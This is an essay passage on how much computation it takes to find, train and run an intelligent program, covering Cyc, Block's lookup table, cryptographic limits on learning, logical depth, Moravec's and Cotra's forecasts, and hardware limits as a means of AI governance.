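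Cyc was an attempt to give programs common sense. Since 1984, Douglas Lenat's team has entered facts about the world by hand, in a form that a program can reason with. The company behind Cyc now claims 25 million axioms, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. In the 2008 debate, Hanson thought this approach was promising, while Yudkowsky thought that Cyc knew almost nothing about the real world. Yudkowsky proposed replacing all the English names in a program with random symbols to see what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before, but he thought Cyc would have little left beyond some simple mathematics. Language models have since overtaken Cyc in almost every area.

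Cyc is fairly good evidence that slow computers weren't the main obstacle to handwritten AI, since its team had 40 years of ever faster machines and still didn't succeed in writing one. But it is poor evidence that anyone could have written an AI in 1977. So far as anyone knows, only evolution and machine training have ever produced a broad ability, and both work largely by trial and error. That doesn't prove that insight can't produce one, but people who rely on insight to defend the old claims have no example of it doing so.

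### A lookup table that can hold a conversation

Premise 2 is only that a suitable program would run on the machine, and it is easy to describe programs that would run but that nobody could produce. As an extreme example, the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagines a machine with a list of every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random a conversation that begins with that sentence and types the next line. After the judge replies, it picks a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would pass any one-hour test of conversation, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because people thought of every reply in advance.

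The list is very long. Suppose there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, a figure Block admits is arbitrary, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. There are then 10^1500 possible conversations. Even if the list holds only one reply to each remark, so that only the judge's 50 sentences vary, it contains 10^750 conversations, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

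Yet the machine needs only about 50 comparisons to find the judge's sentence among 10^15 in alphabetical order, because each comparison halves the number left. McCarthy's PDP-10 could do that in well under a second if the storage could deliver each entry immediately. Measured by operations alone, the computers of 1976 were therefore much faster than human conversation requires.

Someone who accepts premise 2 can fairly reply that storage is part of the machine, so a PDP-10 with 10^750 entries is no longer a PDP-10. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, mentions a similar proposal by Dowe and Hajek, who would require a program to be of reasonable size so that it has to compress its information about the world. An old computer's small memory imposes this condition. A model with 14 million parameters, for example, can't contain a prepared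 answer to every question, so if it answers well, it must be doing something other than looking up answers.

A memory limit doesn't exclude smaller tables, though. Suppose the staff of the 1977 laboratory will ask 1,000 questions next year. A file with an excellent 100-word answer to each would take up about 600 KB, half the PDP-10's memory, and the computer could print any of them instantly. One of the possible arrangements of those bytes is this file, so in a sense it already exists. But to write it, somebody would have to know every question and its answer in advance.

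Block's definition of conversational intelligence requires sensible replies to anything the judge might have typed, so it excludes this file. Premise 2 must therefore require at least that the program fits in the machine's memory and that it works for questions its author did not foresee.

Block wanted to refute the idea that behaviour alone makes something intelligent. His argument required only that the machine be logically possible, and he was not discussing hardware. *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines*, which *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) introduces, rejects even that possibility. McCarthy knew of the problem long before Block. In 1956 he and Claude Shannon wrote that a definition of thinking must consider "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses".

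McDermott objects to the comparison with a toaster. He points out that people would not have to think up the replies, because a computer could run a model of a human mind on every possible conversation and store the results. He argues that the table would then be a rearranged version of the model, and perhaps as intelligent. The PDP-10 needs only 50 comparisons because another machine has already run the model through 10^750 conversations. Trained weights are similar, though on a far smaller scale, since inference can use little computation only because training has already used much more.

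### Small programs that nobody can learn

The table is too large to produce. Cryptography has examples of much smaller programs that are easy to run but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to find.

Suppose Alice publishes a rule for encoding numbers sent to her: cube the number, divide by 33 and keep the remainder. To send her 5, Bob cubes it to get 125 and sends the remainder, 26. Alice decodes 26 by raising it to the seventh power and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33, which gives 5. Her decoding program is tiny, and the number 7 is the only part of it that is secret.

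An eavesdropper, Eve, can encode as many numbers as she likes with the public rule. Each coded message, paired with its original number, is an example she could use to train a neural network. If Alice uses 33, Eve will soon find the decoding rule. But if Alice uses a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes, nobody knows a practical way to find the rule, although the decoding program is still short.

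In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), Kearns and Valiant turned this into a theorem about learning. They considered several simple kinds of program, including shallow neural networks whose units each add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. They showed that any method that could efficiently learn every such network from examples could also be used to break RSA, the encryption system in the example above. This holds even if the method does only slightly better than guessing, and whatever form of program it produces. So if RSA is secure, no efficient method can learn every small network of this kind from examples.

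Distillation lets a student question a teacher that already has the ability, but the student may still be unable to learn it efficiently. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov showed that, under similar assumptions, a learner can't efficiently learn some small circuits even if it can choose its own questions and get the right answers.

In August 1977, *Scientific American* printed a message that RSA's inventors had encoded using a 129-digit number. Decoding it required a second, secret number of about the same length, or some 54 bytes. A PDP-10 given that number could have decoded the message in a few seconds, but the message remained secret until 1994, when about 600 volunteers split the 129-digit number into its two prime factors. That work would have taken a machine like the PDP-10 around 5,000 years, even with a 1981 factoring method that nobody knew when the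 message appeared. The computers of 1977 could therefore have run the decoding program but, in practice, could not have found it.

None of this proves that an intelligent program is equally hard to find. Kearns and Valiant's result concerns the worst case, where the method has to succeed for every circuit of a given kind, whatever the examples look like. Human language isn't designed to hide its rules, and training has already found weights that handle it well. The theorem also describes how the work grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't give the number of operations for a particular model and computer. It matters more for programs that nobody has found yet. Someone who supposes that a human-level mind would fit in a Cray-1's 8 MB can't assume that training would ever find it.

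Alice wrote her program in moments, without learning from examples, because she chose the primes herself. McCarthy could cite her case as some support, but researchers studying intelligence didn't choose its rules, so they are more in Eve's position.

### Advice

Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, use the term "advice" for helpful information that a machine is given without having to compute it. Advice is a string of symbols that may depend on the length of the question but not on its content, and the definition doesn't specify how the string is produced.

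Advice can be impossible to compute. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can always tell whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. But if the advice for a list of 1,000 programs is a string of 1,000 bits, with a 1 for each program that stops, even a very weak computer can look up the answers immediately.

The advice can be even shorter. If 613 of the programs stop, the number 613 is enough, and any number up to 1,000 fits into 10 bits. The computer runs all the programs side by side until 613 have stopped, which shows that the other 387 never will. This may take an enormous time. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) describes the same tradeoff between space and time for all programs at once. A number called Omega holds the answers in exponentially less space than a plain list, but using it is hopelessly slow.

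By premise 2, a computer with a few hundred bytes of memory is adequate for a task that no computer can do in general. One can accept this, since the right bits in that memory would work. But then "adequate" describes the machine together with bits supplied from outside, no matter how hard they are to find, and we learn little about the machine itself by calling it adequate.

Trained weights resemble advice, because developers fix them in advance and the program uses the same ones for every question. Unlike advice in general, they are known to have been computed, with a known amount of computation. Advice is therefore a reason for caution about how much premise 2 allows, but it isn't evidence that weights are hard to obtain. McCarthy had general doubts about complexity theories. He thought they were relevant, but believed that success in solving problems depends on properties that neither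 complexity theorists nor AI researchers had managed to identify.

### Logical depth

A measure of how much computation went into an object would be more useful here. The physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, proposed one and called it logical depth. Roughly, it is the time a standard computer needs to produce the object from its shortest description. Some strings of a million digits show how it works:

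- A million zeros have a very short description, and a computer can print them quickly from it, so they are shallow.
- A million random digits have no description shorter than the digits themselves. The computer only has to copy them out, so they are shallow too.
- The second million digits of pi look random, but a short program can calculate two million digits and throw away the first half. That takes much longer than copying, so these digits may be deep. Nobody has proved it, because a short, fast program might exist.

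Formally, an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than time d could be shortened by at least s bits. A program that lists a million digits of pi is fast, but it is over three million bits long and could be shortened to a tiny fraction of that length, so it doesn't count as a likely origin of the digits.

Bennett proved that no fast process can turn a shallow object into a deep one, except by unlikely luck, but copying a deep object is easy. He compares a flask of sterile broth with the same flask after someone adds a single bacterium. The second will soon be full of bacteria, while the first might take geological ages to produce one. Similarly, the tape gives the 1977 laboratory a finished program without the long computation needed to find it.

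Jukic argues in a blog post that trained weights are deep, so somebody has to do the computation, but adds that the training text is already deep and some of the weights' depth comes from it. The sizes of GPT-2's weights and training text also weaken the argument. The weights take up 3 GB at 16 bits each and the text takes up 40 GB, so even a well-compressed version of the text would probably be longer than the weights. If so, "train this network on this text" is not the shortest description of the weights, and Bennett's definition gives no reason to count the training time.

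Bennett also defines depth relative to something already given, which suits this case better. If the laboratory has the training text, the training program is a short description of how to get from the text to the weights, and the only known way to carry it out takes about 10^21 operations. So GPT-2's weights may well be deep relative to its training text, though nobody can rule out a faster method.

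Even if trained weights are deep, that depth belongs to one exact set of weights, and many other sets would perform as well. nanochat, a different model, reached GPT-2's level with about a twenty-third of the operations. Bennett makes a related point that rocks billions of years old are not deep if a computer could simulate their ageing quickly. Similarly, a long training run does not prove that the resulting ability required one.

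Logical depth is also too coarse to compare computers. It is the same for all machines only up to a polynomial, so if one machine takes t steps, another may take t². For GPT-2, that could mean 10^42 steps instead of 10^21. Logical depth helps explain how an object can take a lot of computation to make and very little to copy, but it can't show that a Cray-1 was too slow to make the object.

### How hardware affects which ideas people find

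Theory does not settle how much computation it takes to find an intelligent program. History provides more evidence about what it takes to find the method, which is a separate question.

LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, argues that slow multiplication delayed backpropagation, the method of working backwards through a network to find how to adjust each weight. From the 1950s to the 1980s, most researchers used neurons that were either on or off. Such neurons take less compute because their inputs are 0 or 1, so the computer can add up weights without multiplying.

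Backpropagation doesn't work with neurons that are either on or off. Suppose a neuron switches on when its total input exceeds 1, and it ought to be on, but the total is 0.6. Raising a weight slightly brings the total to 0.61, but the neuron stays off, so the training program can't detect that the change helped. With a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, the output goes from 0.401 to 0.404, and the program can detect the improvement. LeCun says sigmoids became practical only when workstations approached a million multiplications and additions a second, in the late 1980s.

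That threshold can't be strict. The Sun workstation that trained LeCun's digit reader in 1989 did only about 120,000 multiplications and additions a second. McCarthy's PDP-10 takes perhaps 15 microseconds for one multiplication and one addition, so it could have trained the same network in six days of pure arithmetic, or perhaps two weeks in all. And dbrll's PDP-11 trained its network without any floating-point hardware.

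LeCun's explanation still plausibly accounts for what researchers were willing to try. A laboratory in 1976 would have had to give up its shared computer for two weeks to test an idea nobody had reason to believe in, and then do it again after finding a mistake. He writes that "the tools at our disposal fashion our thoughts more than we care to admit". He attributes the loss of interest in neural networks in the mid-1990s to other causes besides slow computers, including a lack of large datasets, the labour of writing the software, and institutions' reluctance to share it.

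MIT FutureTech goes further and argues that algorithms are "downstream of compute". By its account, many of the essential ideas came early. Shannon showed in 1948 how to predict the next piece of a text from statistics. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a trainable artificial neuron, in 1957 and was discussing deeper networks by 1962. Several people found early versions of backpropagation before it caught on. But they had no computer on which these ideas gave impressive results. With faster machines, the group thinks, researchers would have seen sooner which ideas were worth pursuing, and more people and money would have followed. It quotes a 1990 complaint by Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr that slow computers kept their networks small.

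The early versions of backpropagation fit this argument only partly. They show that people can have an idea without the hardware to exploit it, as McCarthy would expect. But having the idea wasn't enough, because nobody could tell that it was more valuable than hundreds of others. Moravec reported in 1998 that AI programs tended to improve at the pace at which researchers got faster computers, and the difficulty of telling which ideas were valuable could be one reason. Nobody can test how much sooner the missing ideas would have come with faster machines, so that is a matter of judgement.

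BlueGene/L could have trained GPT-2 in a matter of weeks in 2005, which makes it the hardest case to explain by hardware alone. Nobody had invented large language models, and the computer's owners cared about nuclear weapons, but dynomight asks why nobody had invented the models or built such a computer for them. dynomight answers that nobody knew there was anything to find. When the United States set out for the Moon in 1961, engineers understood the physics and everybody knew what success would look like. Researchers in 2000, by contrast, didn't know how to make language models much better, what that would cost, how long it would take or how good the result would be. So they took small steps, and cheaper computing made each step easier to try and more likely to attract others.

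dynomight illustrates this with a thought experiment. Civilisation collapses, and a thousand years later people have rebuilt the technology of 2005. They remember only one thing about language models, that 10^21 operations and a great deal of text are enough to train one that writes usefully. dynomight thinks they would get there sooner than we did, and that seems right. They would still have to invent something like the transformer, but they would know that the search was worth paying for.

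The same sentence would have helped the 1977 laboratory much less. Its staff would have learned that such a program existed, but a short calculation would have shown that their Cray-1 could not find it by this method in their lifetimes.

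## What follows for forecasts based on hardware

Many forecasts of AI estimate how much computation a human-level system needs, then predict the year in which that much will be available. The result depends on whether the estimate is for training the system or for running it. Forecasters who count only the computation needed to run it will expect AI too early. The opposite mistake is to assume that running a system takes as much computation as training it, and to conclude that AI will stay scarce and confined to giant data centres.

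### Moravec's forecast

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec replaced his 1976 figures with an estimate based on the retina. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer needs a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS, to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. He put the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, allowing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses.

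Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's speed against Deep Blue. An ordinary computer would need about 3 million MIPS to examine chess positions as fast as Deep Blue did, which is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Stockfish 8 plays at Kasparov's level with about 460 positions a second, or 7 MIPS at Moravec's figure of 16,000 instructions per position. The same reasoning would put the whole brain at about 200 MIPS, so the agreement with Deep Blue is weak evidence about the brain's speed.

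Moravec expected supercomputers to pass 10^14 instructions a second within a decade and home computers to reach that speed before 2030. He was about right on both. BlueGene/L passed that speed by 2005, and Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, can do 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second. Memory has lagged far behind. The card has 24 GB, about 1/4,000 of what he estimated for a brain.

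Critics sometimes treat Moravec's estimates as a failed forecast of AI itself. According to the wiki page *Hans Moravec*, he predicted human-level AI by 2010. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he wrote that his calculations for the 1988 book implied a $10,000 machine would have enough computing power by about 2020 or 2030. He also recalled raising his estimate for the brain from 10^12 operations a second in the 1970s to 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. All three figures are for running a mind and leave out the computation needed to produce one.

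Moravec did know that training takes more compute than inference. In the 1998 paper, he expected factories to train robots' programs on supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, and then copy the results into every robot. With today's methods, a factor of 1,000 isn't enough. A language model that used all of the robot computer's 10^14 operations a second to generate ten tokens a second would have 5 trillion parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take 3 × 10^27 operations, or about 950 years on the factory's supercomputer.

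### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, separately estimated the compute needed to run and to train transformative AI (TAI). She calls a model transformative if many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 operations a second, and she assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on her report, pointed out that a supercomputer in Japan could already do 10^17. If running the model were all that mattered, the hardware would have been fast enough in 2020.

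To get from running to training, she used this formula:

Training operations = F × H × KP^α

- F is the number of operations the model does per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in a second.
- P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14.
- KP^α is the number of training examples that a model of this size needs, with K and α taken from studies of existing models.
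- H is the length of each example in subjective seconds. Cotra called it the effective horizon, meaning roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.

H was her biggest uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word can learn from each word, but one that runs a company might get feedback on a decision only years later. Depending on H, her central estimates ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations. A computer that does 10^17 operations a second would take about three million years to do even 10^31.

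She gave these estimates 65% of the weight. Most of the rest went to other biological comparisons, including all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution (10^41 operations) and the brain's computation from birth to adulthood. She then forecast when falling prices, better algorithms and larger budgets would make such training affordable. According to Epoch AI's explanation of the report, this gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a median date of 2052. Counting the training therefore delayed her date by about three decades.

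That forecast now looks too late. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that she expected effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at 30% a year and Epoch AI later put at 200%. Updating her model with Epoch AI's figures gives 2030.

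Her estimate of inference compute may also have been too high, and converting it to training compute magnifies any error. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model 100 times as large takes 10,000 times as much computation to train, because it has more parameters and needs more text. If Byrnes is right that 10^14 operations a second are enough rather than 10^16, the training estimate falls by a factor of about 10,000.

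Judging by recent models, her training estimates also look too high. MIT FutureTech assumes that a leading model takes 10^26 operations to train. If methods have improved threefold a year since 2020, training the same model with 2020 methods would have taken about 7 × 10^28 operations, over 100 times less than the low end of her range. Yet METR found in November 2026 that the best public models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. That is a lot of ability for so little computation by her standards, though it isn't a second Industrial Revolution so far.

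### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole approach because brains and programs use computation in different ways. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year a computer can draw 20 watts. He thought a brain's operations per second were no better a guide. The computation needed to build an AI depends on people's knowledge of how to build one, which nobody can plot on a graph.

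The distinction between training and running a model answers part of this objection. It explains why computers as fast as a brain didn't bring human-level AI, and Yudkowsky accepts that explanation. The wiki page *Bio Anchors* paraphrases him as saying that Moravec went wrong by ignoring the training phase. The 6ND rule also doesn't depend on biology, since it comes from counting a program's operations. Cotra needs the brain mainly to estimate how large the model should be. The objection still applies to that estimate, because a program might need far more or far fewer operations than a brain to do the same work.

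The distinction doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about knowledge. The training estimate is for methods known in 2020, with allowance for steady improvement, and somebody might discover a method that needs much less compute. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of his criticism targets assumptions about how AI will be developed that Cotra's report explicitly doesn't make. Epoch AI suggests treating the forecast date as a "soft upper bound", since training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to get AI. I think that is the right reading. It makes the forecast much easier to defend but less informative, because it allows AI to arrive at any time before the date.

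Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late, but by February 2026 Alexander saw no sign of the new kind of method that Yudkowsky had expected. Progress was faster than Cotra forecast mainly because researchers improved existing methods faster than she assumed.

### Many copies at once

Hardware overhang usually means that existing computers could support far more capable programs than the ones that exist. For example, an old PC can play chess at Kasparov's level when it runs Stockfish 8. Large training runs create another kind of overhang, because the developer can then use the training computer to run a great many copies of the model.

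Qwen3.8 27B is a good example. Suppose its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3, and took 100 days:

1. Training takes 6ND = 2.4 × 10^24 operations, so the computer must do 2.8 × 10^17 a second.
2. Running takes 2N = 5.4 × 10^10 operations per token, so the same computer can generate 5.2 million tokens a second.
3. At ten tokens a second each, that is enough for 520,000 copies.

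In general, a computer that trains a model on D tokens in T seconds can run 3D/(rT) copies of that model at r tokens a second each, whatever the model's size.

This is an upper limit because it counts only arithmetic. Training at that speed takes about 350 Nvidia B200 chips running at 40% of their peak. A copy that is working on a long problem and has processed 50,000 tokens needs about 13 GB to store its record of them. A B200 has room for the model, at one byte per parameter, and about 12 such records. All the chips together could run about 4,000 copies, each at up to 40 tokens a second. Copies that give short answers need much less memory, so many more would fit.

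By Cotra's figures, the overhang would be very large. A computer that finished a training run of 10^33 operations in a year could run about three billion copies of her transformative model at human speed, if it had enough memory. Her forecast therefore implies that transformative AI would be plentiful almost as soon as it existed, however much compute its training took.

The number of copies is so large because current training methods need so much computation. If a model could learn with as little computation as a person, at Byrnes's ratio of about 20 to one, a computer that trained it in a year could run only about 20 copies. The developer would need other computers to run more, and whether those exist depends on how much hardware each copy needs.

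### Claims about present hardware

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gave a 75% probability that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed. By human-level, he meant as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumed people already knew how to build such a system and had spent about three years making it more efficient.

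The card's speed is close to his upper limit of 10^14 operations a second for the brain. It can read 1,000 GB a second from memory, so if a mind holds 10 GB of information, the card can read all of it 100 times a second. His later limit of 100 GB is four times what the card can hold, but he kept the 75% figure.

Jacob Cannell replied that the card reaches its full speed only when it can use each number many times after fetching it. He estimated that a program that works like the brain would need about 100 cards, because it would spend most of its time waiting for memory. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected human-level AI to need even more, 3 × 10^17 operations a second, five years after its first demonstration. Some of the gap may come from different assumptions about methods, because Byrnes expects that building the AI he has in mind will first require important new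 ideas.

Byrnes claims only that the PC is enough to run such an AI. This doesn't imply that the AI is near, or that the PC's owner could train it. The claim matters for what happens after somebody discovers how to build one. Some people, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have argued that developing human-level AI sooner is safer because less hardware will already exist to run it. Byrnes thinks it's too late for that to work. By early 2023, Nvidia had apparently sold about 130,000 of these cards, mostly to individuals.

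In *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, Cogliati asked which computers are too weak to be dangerous. The table gives some of the answers and shows which sense of "enough" each answer's reason concerns.

| Computer | Cogliati's verdict | Main reason | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | Almost certainly safe | A 20,000-word vocabulary doesn't fit in its memory | Running |
| Cray-1 | Probably safe | Nobody has created human-level AI on one in nearly 50 years | Discovery |
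| Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer of 2011 | Probably dangerous | It could have trained LaMDA, a Google language model, in under a year | Training |
| A top-ten supercomputer of 2023 | Almost certainly dangerous | It is faster than an estimate of the human brain | Running |

The argument about the Cray-1 shows that people are unlikely to create a dangerous AI on one by accident, but a Cray-1 might still be able to run a program developed on a larger computer.

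Cogliati's argument about Watson contains a mistake. It takes 123 trillion operations a second as the speed of LaMDA's whole training run, which lasted 57.7 days, but that is the speed of one chip, and Google used 1,024. One chip would have done 6 × 10^20 operations in that time, enough to train LaMDA's 137 billion parameters on only 750 million tokens, which is far too few. At 80 trillion operations a second, Watson would have needed more than a century to train LaMDA, but its arithmetic was fast enough to run the finished model at up to 290 tokens a second.

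### Rules for training runs and rules for chips

A rule that restricts large training runs is based on the assumption that training a dangerous model requires a very large computer. A single RTX 4090 would need about 38,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, so regulators can ignore gaming PCs and watch the large data centres. This approach gets harder as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, then after four years 1,000 of these cards could train a model as capable as today's 10^26-operation model in under six months.

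Such a rule also does little once somebody has copied the weights. Byrnes expects trained weights to reach the dark web sooner or later. Once they do, anyone with a computer that can run the model can use it. Byrnes also notes that adapting a finished model takes far less computation than training one.

To prevent this, Cogliati proposed that the world stop making powerful chips and remove those that exist. The legal limit on owning chips would have to be at least 1,000 times lower than the level considered safe, because people can connect many small computers. In January 2026, Cogliati wrote that being sure might require going back to home computers of about 1985.

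The limit is so low because nobody knows how little hardware a human-level program needs. Cogliati cites Yudkowsky's guess about a home computer from 1995, but that guess allowed for centuries of work. A rule intended to last 20 years doesn't have to guard against everything programmers might achieve in a thousand years, so its limit could be much higher.

People could also find better methods through experiments too small for either rule to cover, unless the chip limit were extremely low. Byrnes thinks a startup or a university group could well be the first to find a much more efficient method, because researchers run far more experiments on small computers than on the largest ones. Cogliati would therefore restrict research as well as computers, and expects research to be harder to restrict.
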